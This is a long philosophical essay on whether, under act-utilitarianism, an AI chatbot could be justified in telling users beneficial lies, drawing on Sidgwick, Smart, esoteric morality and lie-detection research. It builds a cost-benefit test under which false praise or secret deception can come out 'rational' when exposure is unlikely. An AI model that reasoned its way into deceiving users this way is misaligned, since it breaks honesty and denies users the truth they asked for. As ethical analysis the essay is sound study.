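# Act-utilitarianism and beneficial lies by AI systems: what the speaker would have to know

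## What must be weighed before a lie can be called right

Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative produces more total welfare. It is a form of consequentialism, which holds that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. It contains no separate prohibition on lying, so the same test applies to lies as to any other act. Philosophers developed this view with human speakers in mind, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give advice and criticism on an enormous scale. Anyone who wanted such a system to do as much good as possible would have to ask whether it should sometimes tell people falsehoods for their own benefit. Under act-utilitarianism, the answer depends on predicting how the lie would affect everyone, compared with what else the speaker could have done.

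### Acts, rules and welfare

J. J. C. Smart gives the best-known modern statement of act-utilitarianism in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Bernard Williams wrote the other half, a critique. Much of Smart's essay updates the system in Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, and both Smart and Sidgwick held that some lies are right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a more exact formula, which subtracts the total bad an act brings to everyone from the total good and compares the result with the same figure for every incompatible act open to the agent on that occasion. "Everyone" includes the speaker, the hearer and people who never hear of the conversation, all counted equally. "Open to the agent" limits the comparison to things the agent would do if he or she chose, and Smart counted doing nothing among them. He also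 held that if two acts tie for the best results, both are right. A rule-utilitarian, by contrast, judges an act by the consequences of a rule that everyone should act that way in like circumstances, and may therefore condemn a lie that does more good than the truth.

Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes hedonists, who count only pleasure and pain, from those who count the satisfaction of desires and those who count a wider range of goods, such as knowledge or health. The disagreement matters more for lies than for most acts, because a lie can give someone pleasure that rests on a false belief. A hedonist counts that pleasure in full. On a desire theory it may count for less, since a person who wants to have written a good story does not get what she wants just by being told that she has. Some pluralists,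 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hold that false belief is bad in itself, so they count some harm in every successful lie, even one that never causes pain.

Smart expected disputes about what welfare is to make little difference in practice, where disagreements about cause and effect usually matter far more. That seems too optimistic for lies that please, because theories of welfare can disagree about whether the lie's intended effect is a benefit. The word "welfare" can stay neutral between these theories, as long as whoever adds up the consequences uses the same theory throughout.

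### Right acts and rational acts

No speaker knows all the consequences of an act beforehand. Smart therefore called an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to produce the best results on the evidence available to the agent. In his example, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river to save a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. In Smart's terms, the rescue was wrong, though it was rational for the man to attempt it.

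Some utilitarians object to this usage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they judge acts by their foreseeable consequences, so they would say that the rescuer acted rightly. The disagreement is partly about words, since both camps can agree that the rescue was the best choice on the evidence and that it ended badly. Smart's vocabulary at least distinguishes those two facts.

Luck can make a lie turn out badly or well. Suppose a speaker praises a bad manuscript without considering the consequences, and the praise happens to keep the author working until she produces a good one, with no harm to anybody. If no other reply would have done as well, the lie was right. It was also irrational, because nothing the speaker knew supported it. In Smart's sense, even an agent who calculates the consequences acts irrationally if they reach the correct answer through unscientific reasoning,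 because they were correct only by luck.

So a lie can be right even if no one knows anything about its effects, because its rightness depends on what those effects actually are. But a speaker who wants to choose rationally needs information about them, and thinking that the lie will probably help is not enough. Smart tells the speaker to maximize probable benefit, which is different from picking the act that will probably be beneficial. Suppose a lie has a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit of welfare and a 10% chance of losing 20. It will probably do good, but its expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so a speaker who could keep quiet without losing any welfare would do better to keep quiet.

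Smart admitted that nobody can put a number on most of the probabilities involved in moral choices, and that utilitarianism lacks a secure theoretical basis until someone produces an adequate theory of objective probability. He pointed out that ordinary prudence has the same problem. A man deciding whether to emigrate weighs a pleasanter life against the chance of political upheaval or an epidemic, and he does so without figures. Numbers in an example of this kind therefore show which quantities a speaker has to compare, but they do not make those quantities easier to find out.

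### What counts as a lie

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false, presents as sincere, and makes so that the hearer will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires that the speaker make a statement to another person, believe it to be false, and intend that person to believe it. White lies meet all these conditions. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. The hearer need not believe the statement either, although a lie that the hearer sees through will rarely bring the benefit the speaker intended.

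Silence is not a lie unless the parties have agreed on it as a signal. Polite formulas are harder to classify. Sidgwick held that the duty to speak the truth concerns the beliefs speakers expect their words to produce in their listeners, whatever the words ordinarily mean. A man who says he has "great pleasure in accepting" a tiresome invitation therefore deceives nobody if everyone understands the phrase as a courtesy. Sidgwick thought common sense was less sure about saying "not at home" to turn away a visitor, because someone from the country might take it literally. A chatbot's stock compliment at the start of an answer raises the same difficulty, since some users may believe what others recognize as an empty courtesy.

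True statements can also mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but an act-utilitarian will not think much better of her for that, because a false belief does the same damage whether a lie or a misleading truth caused it. An act-utilitarian therefore has to weigh the consequences of a misleading truth in the same way as those of a lie, and cannot fairly count it as an honest alternative.

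Several philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive, a dispute that *Lying and Deception* examines. The dispute does not affect ordinary beneficial lies, which help the hearer by being believed.

### The AI speaker

An AI speaker is a deployed language model that answers very many people. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Faisal put ChatGPT's weekly audience at about 1.2 billion that December (*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots*, 2026).

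Researchers disagree about whether such a system can lie at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that current systems "can neither lie nor con". On this view, lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, whereas a language model only reproduces formal relationships between words. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a definition that experimenters can measure. It classes false output as hallucination when the model lacks the answer, and as lying when the model has the answer but an instruction or some other goal favours a falsehood. The measure of lying is one minus the probability of a correct answer under that pressure. This definition identifies behaviour that it would be wrong to call a mistake, though it does not show that a model has intentions in any rich sense.

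Philosophers of language raise a separate worry about whether AI systems can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer a middle category of "proto-assertion", based on how the capacity to assert develops.

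An act-utilitarian can leave these questions open, because a person who reads a falsehood and believes it will feel and do much the same things whether or not the system had an intention like a person's. For an AI speaker, "believes false" can mean that the system has the contrary answer available and would give it if nothing favoured the falsehood. "So that the hearer will believe it" can mean that training or instructions favour the falsehood because of the likely effects of the hearer's belief. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss the use of AI systems to make assertions on behalf of human agents. Someone who thinks the real liar is the company behind the model can treat the company as the chooser, and the welfare at stake will be the same.

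### A weak short story and an inequality

A new writer gives an AI system a short story and asks whether it is good. The system correctly judges that it is weak. Requests of this general kind are common. Two-thirds of the writing tasks people bring to ChatGPT involve changing, critiquing or translating text they supply themselves, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

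Suppose that three replies are possible. "It is excellent" would yield 4 units of welfare. A tactful true criticism, which picks out what works and suggests what to fix, would yield 3. The blunt truth would yield −2. All the figures in this example are invented to show the structure of the comparison and are not evidence about writers or chatbots.

The lie should be compared with the best honest option, i.e. the true answer, partial answer or refusal that would do most good. Here that is the tactful criticism, so the direct gain in welfare from the lie over the best honest option, B for short, is 4 − 3 = 1. Comparing the lie with the blunt truth would give a gain of 6, but 5 of those 6 units are the benefit of tact, which the writer can have without any lie. B therefore depends partly on the speaker's skill. It is larger for a clumsy critic, whose only true answer is a wounding one, than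 for a speaker who can put an unwelcome judgement kindly, and language models are good at fluent phrasing.

Against B stand the costs that the figure of 4 leaves out. Let p be the probability that the lie comes to light, and L the welfare lost through damaged trust if it does. S is the expected welfare cost of the further false beliefs and choices to which the lie leads, as when the writer sends the story to twenty magazines unrevised. C is the lie's share of harms that appear only when speakers tell many such lies, for instance if praise from AI systems stops carrying any information. The lie has better expected results than honesty only if

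B > pL + S + C

The expected welfare from lying is 4 − pL − S − C, and the best honest option yields 3. Comparing the two and subtracting 3 from both sides leaves B on one side and the costs on the other. Each cost is measured relative to the honest option. Tactful criticism can also give a writer wrong ideas, so S includes only the extra harm from the lie. B is also an estimate, because the writer may not believe the praise.

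If B is 1, L is 10, S is 0.3 and C is 0.1, a 5% chance of exposure brings the costs to 0.9, and the lie passes by 0.1. At 7% the costs are 1.1 and it fails. The break-even point is 6%. If the speaker had wrongly taken B to be 6, the break-even point would have been 56%, and the speaker could have judged a lie beneficial even though it was more likely than not to be exposed.

The inequality is a test of whether a lie is rational, in Smart's sense, when the alternative is honesty. Whether the lie is right depends on what actually happens, so p is irrelevant, since the writer either learns the truth or does not. If the lie with a 7% risk never comes to light, and the other losses turn out as expected, the total loss is 0.4 against a gain of 1. The lie is then beneficial, meaning that its total effects on welfare are better than those of every honest option open to the speaker. It may still not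 be the right act, because under act-utilitarianism it must also be compared with other lies. A milder falsehood, perhaps "it is promising", might have brought nearly the same pleasure with a smaller loss.

The easiest mistake in using the test is to count one harm under two terms. If the 3 units for tactful criticism already include the pleasure of writing a better second draft, the loss of that draft is part of B and cannot be counted again in S. If the writer finds out and stops trusting the system, that loss of trust belongs in L. C should contain only the extra damage lies do as they accumulate, beyond the damage from each one being exposed. A pluralist who holds that false belief is bad in itself must count that badness exactly once, either by lowering the 4 or by adding to S.

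## Why Sidgwick and Smart hold that some lies are right

Most people think that some lies are permissible, and an act-utilitarian agrees, though perhaps for a different reason. If a lie to a sick man is permissible because it does more good than harm, then any other lie with the same balance is permissible too, including many that most people would condemn. Sidgwick reached that conclusion from ordinary morality, by asking what could explain the exceptions people already make. Smart reached it from benevolence, and was usually willing to reject ordinary morality where the two conflicted.

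### The exceptions people already make

Many moralists had treated truthfulness as a self-evident axiom. Sidgwick doubted this, because people who accept the rule disagree about what supports it. Kant thought truthfulness a duty to oneself, since a liar throws away his dignity as a human being. The code of honour condemned only selfish lies, especially those told out of fear. Others believed that each person has a right to hear the truth from others, but can forfeit it. In that case, Sidgwick remarked, it would be strange to let people kill in self-defence but forbid them to lie, if lying would protect them better.

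Sidgwick also found disagreement about what the rule against lying forbids. Some people hold that a man guarding a secret must not lie but may "turn a question aside", or even mislead the questioner. Others reply that anyone who is going to deceive may as well use one method as another.

Sidgwick then turns to exceptions. He says most people would not hesitate to speak falsely to an invalid if that seemed the only way to hide facts that might cause a dangerous shock, and no one shrinks from telling children fictions about matters they are better off not knowing. Later in the book he gives a longer list of people to whom, or by whom, untruths are not clearly thought wrong, including the insane, advocates in court, enemies, robbers, and people who ask what they have no right to ask, when refusing to answer would reveal the secret.

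Sidgwick argued from these exceptions that anyone who accepts even one benevolent lie has admitted that the rule of truthfulness has limits. Neither the rule nor any equally self-evident principle specifies those limits. He could therefore see no way to decide "when and how far" benevolent deception is allowable except by weighing what a particular lie would gain against the danger to people's confidence in one another.

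The claim that no second principle is available is the easiest part of this to doubt. Someone might say that we may lie to children because they cannot yet judge for themselves, and to robbers because they have forfeited their right to the truth, but we owe honesty to every competent adult who asks a fair question. Such a rule would forbid false praise for a weak short story. It accounts for most of Sidgwick's list, but it doesn't easily explain lying to the invalid, who may be competent and has forfeited nothing. He differs from other competent adults in how badly the truth could hurt him, which is a fact about consequences. A critic could still reply that people are wrong to lie to invalids. Bok (2000), in *Henry Sidgwick's Practical Ethics*, criticizes this part of Sidgwick's thought and names paternalism among the premises on which his conclusions about legitimate deceit rest.

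Sidgwick had further evidence that ordinary morality follows consequences without anyone intending it to. People value candour in most speakers, but they hardly expect a diplomat to be candid when he has secrets to keep, or a tradesman to point out the defects in his goods. The diplomat is a fair example, but the tradesman isn't, because customers may have given up hoping for honesty from him. In a later chapter Sidgwick observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule, it has most often done so for its members' convenience, not for the good of the community.

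### Would permitted lies defeat themselves?

One argument for restoring an absolute duty of truthfulness is that if everyone understood that lies were justifiable in certain circumstances, nobody would believe what people said in those circumstances, and the lies would be useless. On this view, a moralist cannot lay down a rule that would defeat itself once people accepted it. Sidgwick gave three answers to this argument.

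Sidgwick denied that a loss of confidence is always bad. If everyone expects people to lie in reply to impertinent questions, legitimate secrets are safer. Rogues benefit from the truthfulness of honest men, and there is no reason to protect that benefit. Such lies may eventually stop working, and people will then stop telling them, but that is no reason not to tell them while they are useful.

He also pointed out that people do not form their beliefs on purely rational grounds, so a lie can still work even where everyone knows that it is permitted. Jurymen know that an advocate's duty is to put his client's story as plausibly as he can, but a skilful advocate often leaves them with the impression that he sincerely believes his client is innocent.

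Neither answer does much to defend the lies at issue here. Distrust protects a secret, but it ruins a compliment because a compliment comforts only a hearer who believes it. The example of the jurymen shows only that a permitted deception can keep part of its effect.

The third answer goes deeper. Sidgwick accepted as an axiom that what is right for one person must be right for everyone in similar conditions. This seems to rule out acting on any maxim, or principle of action, that would do harm if everyone followed it. But the speaker's conditions may include two facts about other people:

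1. The speaker knows that people do not universally accept the maxim.
2. The speaker has a reasoned conviction that the lie will not do much to make them accept it.

Where both hold, the axiom permits the lie for anyone sincerely convinced that few will imitate it. If many people began to imitate it, that conviction would disappear and the lie would no longer be permitted. Sidgwick concluded that the argument points to an important danger in lying, which gives a strong "but not formally conclusive" utilitarian reason to tell the truth.

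### A better rule or a personal exception

The two conditions apply to only one kind of exception. Sidgwick illustrated the other kind with a man who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Utilitarians object to falsehood because it misleads particular people and because it weakens the confidence that people ought to have in each other's statements. In this case it is good to mislead the questioner, who is trying to find out what the law keeps secret. If the lie also makes people distrust everything voters say about their votes, that serves the purpose of the secret ballot. In the terms of the short-story example, S is nothing, and the loss of trust that L and C would normally measure is a gain.

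If these reasons are good for one voter, they are good for all. The voter has therefore found a rule that is more complicated than "never lie" but better, and a utilitarian should want everyone to follow it. He could defend it in public without weakening it.

A personal exception differs in that the speaker would not want others to act as he does, but maintains that his own lie does more good than anything else he could do. Sidgwick saw no fallacy in this, since a bridge that would collapse under an army can carry a single traveller. A sensible doctor who prescribes a diet may recommend an occasional lapse from it. Celibacy is a closer parallel. It would end the human race if everyone chose it, yet people think the choice legitimate because they don't fear that too many will make it.

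Sidgwick nevertheless thought that lies of this kind could rarely be justified. Most people avoid celibacy because they want to marry, and that desire does not fade when they learn that celibacy is permissible. But most people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong for anyone in their position, and that belief would weaken if they came to accept that others may lie when they like. The liar thus relies on a moral feeling that his own justification would destroy if it became widely known. In a society made up only of enlightened utilitarians, he could not use the justification at all, because he would have no reason to expect people in his position to act differently from himself.

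In actual societies, most people's honesty does not depend on utilitarian reasoning, and one person's lie may leave it untouched. Sidgwick granted this, but he thought a conscientious person could very seldom be sure enough of it to justify lying. A speaker who claims a personal exception also weakens current morality without offering a better rule.

False praise for a weak story does not fit the pattern of the secret ballot. If a critic proposed that everyone praise beginners' bad work, the practice would fail once beginners heard of it, because they would stop trusting the praise. So the critic has to claim a personal exception, and must be able to say that few others do the same and that the practice will not spread. A friend reading one manuscript can often say this, but a company whose model gives the same kind of answer to everyone who sends it a story would find it much harder.

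### Secrecy

If the case for a lie depends on its not being imitated, it also depends on who hears about it. Sidgwick accepted this. He held that it may be right to do something and recommend it privately when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He also held that an act may be right if done in comparative secrecy when it would be wrong "in the face of the world". If the agent can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, he thought, the act may be right even though it would be wrong to recommend it to anybody.

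Sidgwick admitted that this is paradoxical, and that ordinary people think secrecy cannot make a bad action good. He thought their opinion was useful, because public disapproval cannot restrain acts that nobody finds out about, people are already too inclined to hide their wrongdoing, and concealment would usually damage the agent's own habit of truthfulness. He therefore suggested that utilitarians should keep comparatively secret even the opinion that secrecy can make an act right. He thought it might be best for most people to reject utilitarianism altogether, if its vague and complex calculations would lead them astray.

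Philosophers call this doctrine "esoteric morality", and Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", the outlook of colonial officials who keep one code for themselves and teach another to the people they rule. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) defend it most fully in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a paper they published in English in 2010. They give an example for each of Sidgwick's claims. In one, a general sends a deserter with two small children to duties behind the lines so that the children will not grow up without a father. The army would suffer if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, so the general acts rightly only if hardly anyone finds out. In another, a surgeon could kill one patient during a delicate brain operation and use the organs to save four others without anyone suspecting it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer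 accept that the surgeon would act rightly if secrecy were perfect.

John Rawls and Bernard Gert both required the principles of any moral theory to be suitable for public acceptance. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that this requirement settles by definition whether an act can be justified when it has the best results only if nobody knows about it, and that the question needs an argument. They also denied that someone who acts in secret claims a special privilege, since he must be willing for anyone else to do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including the secrecy.

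Brad Hooker thinks that right acts are those permitted by the code whose general acceptance would have the best results. He dismissed Sidgwick's position as "paternalistic duplicity", but his own code allows people to break other rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore imagined an army of very stupid soldiers who can defend their country only if they follow the rule "stay at your post unless ordered to retreat". One genius among them correctly judges that resistance has become useless, and runs. A television crew asks him why he did not stay. Explaining his reasoning would undermine the rule on which the country's defence depends, so he may have to make up a story to prevent a disaster. Hooker's theory then seems to require the sort of deception he condemned. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defended the publicity requirement, under which moral rules must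 be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. He noted that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong consequentialist reasons for avoiding esoteric morality in most circumstances.

In the surgeon's case, the reader knows that nobody will find out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that in reality nobody has that kind of foreknowledge and doctors have their weaknesses, so it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live. This concession matters more for lies than the case itself does. The case shows that secrecy can be part of what makes an act right, but it doesn't help a speaker judge how secret a lie will remain.

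The economist Caplan has used Singer's defence of the doctrine as evidence against Singer's own honesty. After a debate in which Singer urged people to give about 10% of their income to the poor, Caplan concluded in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that he was "feigning moderation for the greater good". Caplan had suspected a lie before he knew of the paper on secrecy, but the paper made him all but certain. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which Caplan excerpted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agreed that the 10% standard would be an example of esoteric morality if promoting it raised more money than a stricter one. He added that he had not endorsed the figure in recent years, and that he would tell anyone who asked that giving more would do more good. Recommending an easy target need not involve a lie.

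### Smart's charge of rule worship

Smart argued instead against rule-utilitarians. He asked why someone who cares about human happiness should keep a rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good this time. Replying that the rule is usually beneficial does not answer him, because he is asking about a case in which it is not. Nor does replying that things would be better if everybody kept the rule than if nobody did, since some people can keep it while others break it. Smart called the refusal to break a rule in such a case "rule worship".

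The charge first appeared, in harsher words, in Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where "extreme" means act-utilitarian. Smart imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases, which makes it an excellent guide for anyone who is in a hurry or likely to be biased. But suppose someone has worked out the consequences, has perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule this time would give better results. Smart wrote that obeying the rule would then turn it into "a sort of idol".

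Smart made the same point with a nautical almanac, a book of tables that sailors used to work out their position. John Stuart Mill had compared moral rules to such tables. Smart imagined a different astronomy, in which the almanac gave the correct position only 99 times in 100 while a long direct calculation always gave it. A navigator whose correct calculation disagreed with the tables would be foolish to steer by them. But if he was likely to make arithmetic mistakes, he might do better to trust the tables.

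That qualification limits what the argument can prove about lying. Smart showed that a speaker who knows a lie would do the most good has no utilitarian reason to be honest, but he did not show that any speaker ever knows this. He thought that an act-utilitarian who counted the less obvious effects and allowed for his own bias would "rarely" conclude that a rule should be broken.

### The desert-island promise

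In Smart's best-known example, he promises a man dying on a desert island that he will give the man's hoard of gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. After Smart is rescued, he gives it instead to the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which needs a new X-ray machine. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it doesn't weaken general confidence in promises. Smart thought that anyone who condemned him could be accused of heartlessness towards the patients with painful tumours whom the gold could save.

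If Smart meant to keep his promise when he made it, he did not lie to the dying man, even if he broke it later. But the earlier version of the story does contain a lie. Smart noted there that people would ask what the dead man had wanted, and that he would have to say it was a gift to the hospital. As a habitual truth-teller, he would find this very hard. He was "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise, but he regarded this as a fact about his habits and not about what he ought to do. He later said that that printing of the article contained bad errors, but he kept the island example.

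The argument about secrecy applies fully to lies, because the utilitarian objection from public confidence depends on the public finding out, whether the act is a lie or a broken promise. The argument about harm to the other party applies only in part. Sidgwick thought that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations that the promiser deliberately raised. In Smart's island example, the man who held those expectations is dead, so he cannot be disappointed or act on a false belief. But a writer who is told that her weak story is excellent may send it out, stop revising it or give up her job. Smart's example leaves out this harm, S, and most of the risk of exposure. It is therefore a good match for a lie that comforts a dying man, but a poor one for a lie to someone who still has decisions to make.

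The size of the benefit also differs. The hospital can save lives with the gold, while the jockey club has no comparable use for it. Most kind lies do only slightly more good than a tactful truth, so even a slight chance of harm can outweigh the benefit.

### Cannibals, submarines and the usefulness of praise

Smart gave one very clear example of a useful lie. A man whom cannibals are about to boil alive tells them that an imminent eclipse shows the gods' anger at their plans. The example is half a joke, made during a discussion of moral language. It is also an easy case. The lie saves the captive's life at little loss to the cannibals, and honest replies would not save him. He is not lying for the cannibals' own good, and most people already think it permissible to lie to enemies and robbers, a group that would include them. So the example supports the general claim that some lies are right,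 but offers little guidance about lying to people who have come for help.

Smart's discussion of false praise uses a distinction he took from Sidgwick, between the utility of an action and the utility of praising or blaming it. Praise is itself an act, so an act-utilitarian decides whether to give it by looking at its effects. In Smart's example, an act-utilitarian sailor captures the commander of an enemy submarine. Assuming that the sailor is on the right side in a just war, everything the commander did was wrong in Smart's sense, and the better he did it, the worse the results. The sailor should still praise him, because the praise will encourage courage and skill in the sailor's own crew. Similarly, an act-utilitarian among people who believe that wickedness is a sort of stain on the soul may find it useful to call a man "wicked", although he believes in no such stain.

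Smart said outright that a utilitarian may conceal his approval of an action, and may even praise actions he does not approve of. On this view, the value of saying "it is excellent" about the short story depends on its effects on the writer and other people, and only indirectly on whether the story is good. But the submarine commander really was brave, and the sailor can say so honestly. The critic has less to praise in the weak story, but can perhaps still praise some part of it sincerely.

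The same distinction lets an act-utilitarian approve of a lie and also approve of condemning it. Smart wrote that if someone learned of the desert-island promise from a note in a bottle, it would be most rational for that person to condemn him for breaking it, even though he had done the right thing. People's anger at a liar therefore doesn't prove that the lie was wrong, and they have no reason to stop being angry at liars in general just because a lie had good effects.

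### Where Sidgwick and Smart differ

Both men counted a lie's influence on other people among its consequences. Smart distinguished two meanings of "suppose everyone did the same". If the lie will probably cause others to lie, their lies count against it; otherwise, the bad results of everyone lying are irrelevant. Sidgwick similarly required that the lie not spread the maxim behind it.

Sidgwick and Smart argue in different ways. Sidgwick tried to show that people who already excuse some lies are committed to weighing consequences. He also required a justification to hold for everyone in similar conditions, so he asked what class of persons or cases each exception covered. Smart rejected appeals to what ordinary people think, because he thought their moral opinions were partly superstitious and confused, and appealed directly to his readers' benevolence. In the 1973 essay, he also argued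 that a rule with enough exceptions to fit every case would become the rule "maximize probable benefit". If so, Sidgwick's search for a "more complex and delicate rule" is a halfway stage, useful to someone who cannot yet see the consequences of a particular lie.

They also disagreed about whether to publicize utilitarianism. Sidgwick thought it might be best if many people never adopted it. In 1956 Smart had "no hesitation" in saying that utilitarians should spread their doctrine as widely as possible, because he thought the main danger to humanity lay in public affairs and the hydrogen bomb, where act-utilitarianism made for good sense. By 1973 he allowed that it might sometimes be better to support traditional morality than to risk weakening respect for morality altogether. Publicity matters for lying because someone who announces that he will lie whenever it does most good has at least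 warned his hearers. If he hides this policy, he is deceiving them about it even when he isn't telling a lie.

Sidgwick thought that nobody in a community of only act-utilitarians could claim a personal exception. Smart nearly agreed, but he calculated that each member might in theory give himself a very small chance of breaking a useful rule.

### Wronging the hearer

Suppose the writer learns ten years later that her critic always thought the story weak. The praise kept her writing, she has since published good work, and she would not change what happened. She may still feel that the critic wronged her. She had asked for an honest opinion, and the critic decided for her that she should not have it. An act-utilitarian can count her resentment among the lie's bad effects, but cannot count the critic's making that decision for her as bad in itself.

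This is an objection to the theory itself, because better prediction would not answer it. Sidgwick came close to it when he discussed the idea that each person has a right to hear the truth. He replied that people can forfeit the right, as a robber does, or that it may be suspended. But the writer has done nothing to forfeit it, and the reason for suspending it in her case would be the lie's benefit, whose relevance is in dispute.

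To count the wrong of the lie among its bad consequences, an act-utilitarian would have to treat "having been lied to" as a bad state of affairs. Counting false belief as bad in itself, as a pluralist might, is not enough, because the writer would have had the same false belief if her critic had praised the story by an honest mistake. Smart warned against stretching the notion of consequences to include such states. He pointed out that if "the state of having just kept a promise" counts as a good consequence, then someone who keeps promises simply because they are promises becomes a utilitarian, and the word no longer means anything.

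Smart first replied to objections of this kind by charging his opponents with heartlessness. A person who refuses to break a rule when breaking it would prevent suffering seems to care more about the rule than about those who suffer. He added that our reactions to particular cases may be distorted because those cases resemble others that are really different. Perhaps the critic seems to have wronged the writer because most liars are selfish and do harm. Smart suggested that we should use the general principle of benevolence to correct such reactions, rather than change the principle to fit them.

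Smart was less confident about this than his tone sometimes suggests. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had described a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. McCloskey added that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian "happy" to accept that the sheriff should do it. Smart objected that he was not happy about it, though he accepted that a consistent utilitarian must draw this conclusion. He said the example gave him some sympathy with testing principles against particular feelings. But he was no happier about letting hundreds of people die painfully, and he thought it possible that no ethical system could satisfy all sides of our nature.

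The reply is strongest when the stakes are high, as in the cases of McCloskey's sheriff and the desert-island gold. It is much weaker against someone who refuses to tell a weak writer that her story is excellent. Tactful criticism would leave the writer slightly less pleased for an afternoon, and few people would call that heartless. The objector need not be worshipping a rule, either. She may care about the writer and think that caring about someone includes telling them the truth when they ask for it. Smart had conceded that a moral theory that adds principles of justice to benevolence is harder to argue against than one that treats promises as sacred. He also regarded ultimate moral principles as expressions of attitude, so he could not say that such an objector was mistaken, as long as she was clear about what she was giving up.

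Smart also had a reason to be wary of people who lie easily. He thought we should probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame the innocent victim, even if the act was right, because such toughness would make him dangerous when he was tempted to act wrongly. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do such things. This explains people's unease about a benevolent liar by the harm he may later do to others, whereas the writer complained about what the critic did to her.

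Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, offers a version of the complaint that does not assume that deception is wrong. He grants that a consequentialist can consistently say that a theory is true and that some people ought not to believe it, and can treat the wrongness of deception or paternalism as a generalization with exceptions. His objection starts from the claim that any moral theory implies that people should accept certain burdens for the sake of certain benefits. Whether a person can justifiably accept those burdens depends heavily on how things look from her own point of view. If she must not know the theory, she cannot judge the burdens it implies she should accept, so the theory has not justified her share of them.

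Cholbi's target is whole theories, but a single lie raises the same difficulty. The critic's lie gives the writer pleasure but exposes her to a risk, perhaps of twenty rejections. She cannot say whether she accepts this exchange, because the lie works only if she does not know about it. An act-utilitarian can deny that her acceptance is needed, but the value of the exchange is harder to estimate without her, since she knows better than anyone how much encouragement is worth to her and how much she would mind being wrong about her own work.

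## The chance of being found out and the cost in trust

In the short-story example, false praise passed the test at a 5% chance of exposure and failed at 7%. To tell those cases apart, a speaker needs a good estimate of p and must also know L, the welfare lost through damaged trust, which the example set at 10. Both quantities concern little more than one friendship when a friend falsely praises a manuscript, but the same lie from an AI system can affect the trust of people with no connection to the manuscript.

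### One user or all of them

Suppose the writer works out that the system never thought her story excellent. She may stop trusting its opinion of her work, and perhaps its advice on other matters, and so lose whatever good that advice would have done her. Trust can fall more widely if the lie becomes public, for instance because she posts the conversation and a newspaper picks it up. People who learn that the system tells kind lies then have a reason to doubt what it tells them about other subjects, such as their taxes, even if they never asked it about fiction.

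A friend's lie can become public too, but strangers learn little from it about their own friends. A deployed model runs as a great many copies with the same training, so a lie by one copy is evidence about how the others answer. For an AI speaker, it helps to split the term pL in two:

pL = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of private discovery and public exposure, and L₁ and L₂ are the losses each would cause. L₁ covers the writer's own loss, and L₂ covers everyone else's. Public exposure is presumably much rarer than private discovery and much more harmful. It often begins with one user noticing something, so evidence about how people discover lies is relevant to both.

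### How people discover each other's lies

People are poor at spotting a lie as they hear it. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time with no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

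The 47% is not an estimate of p, because the same judges also took 39% of the truths for lies, which made their accusations weak evidence of lying. Accusations would be even weaker evidence in ordinary life, where lies are less common than in experiments that use equal numbers of lies and truths, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If one statement in 20 were a lie and people judged at the same rates, only about 6% of their accusations would be correct. Most people don't routinely make such judgements anyway. Bond and DePaulo found that people regard those they are dealing with as honest.

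When people discover a lie, they usually do so through evidence other than the liar's behaviour, often much later. In 2002 Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and how they detected it. According to Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, the students mostly mentioned reports from other people, physical evidence, conflicts with what they already knew, and confessions. They had usually found out hours, weeks or months after the lie. Across four studies of this type, 82% of the clues people mentioned were of these kinds, and 17% came from the liar's behaviour.

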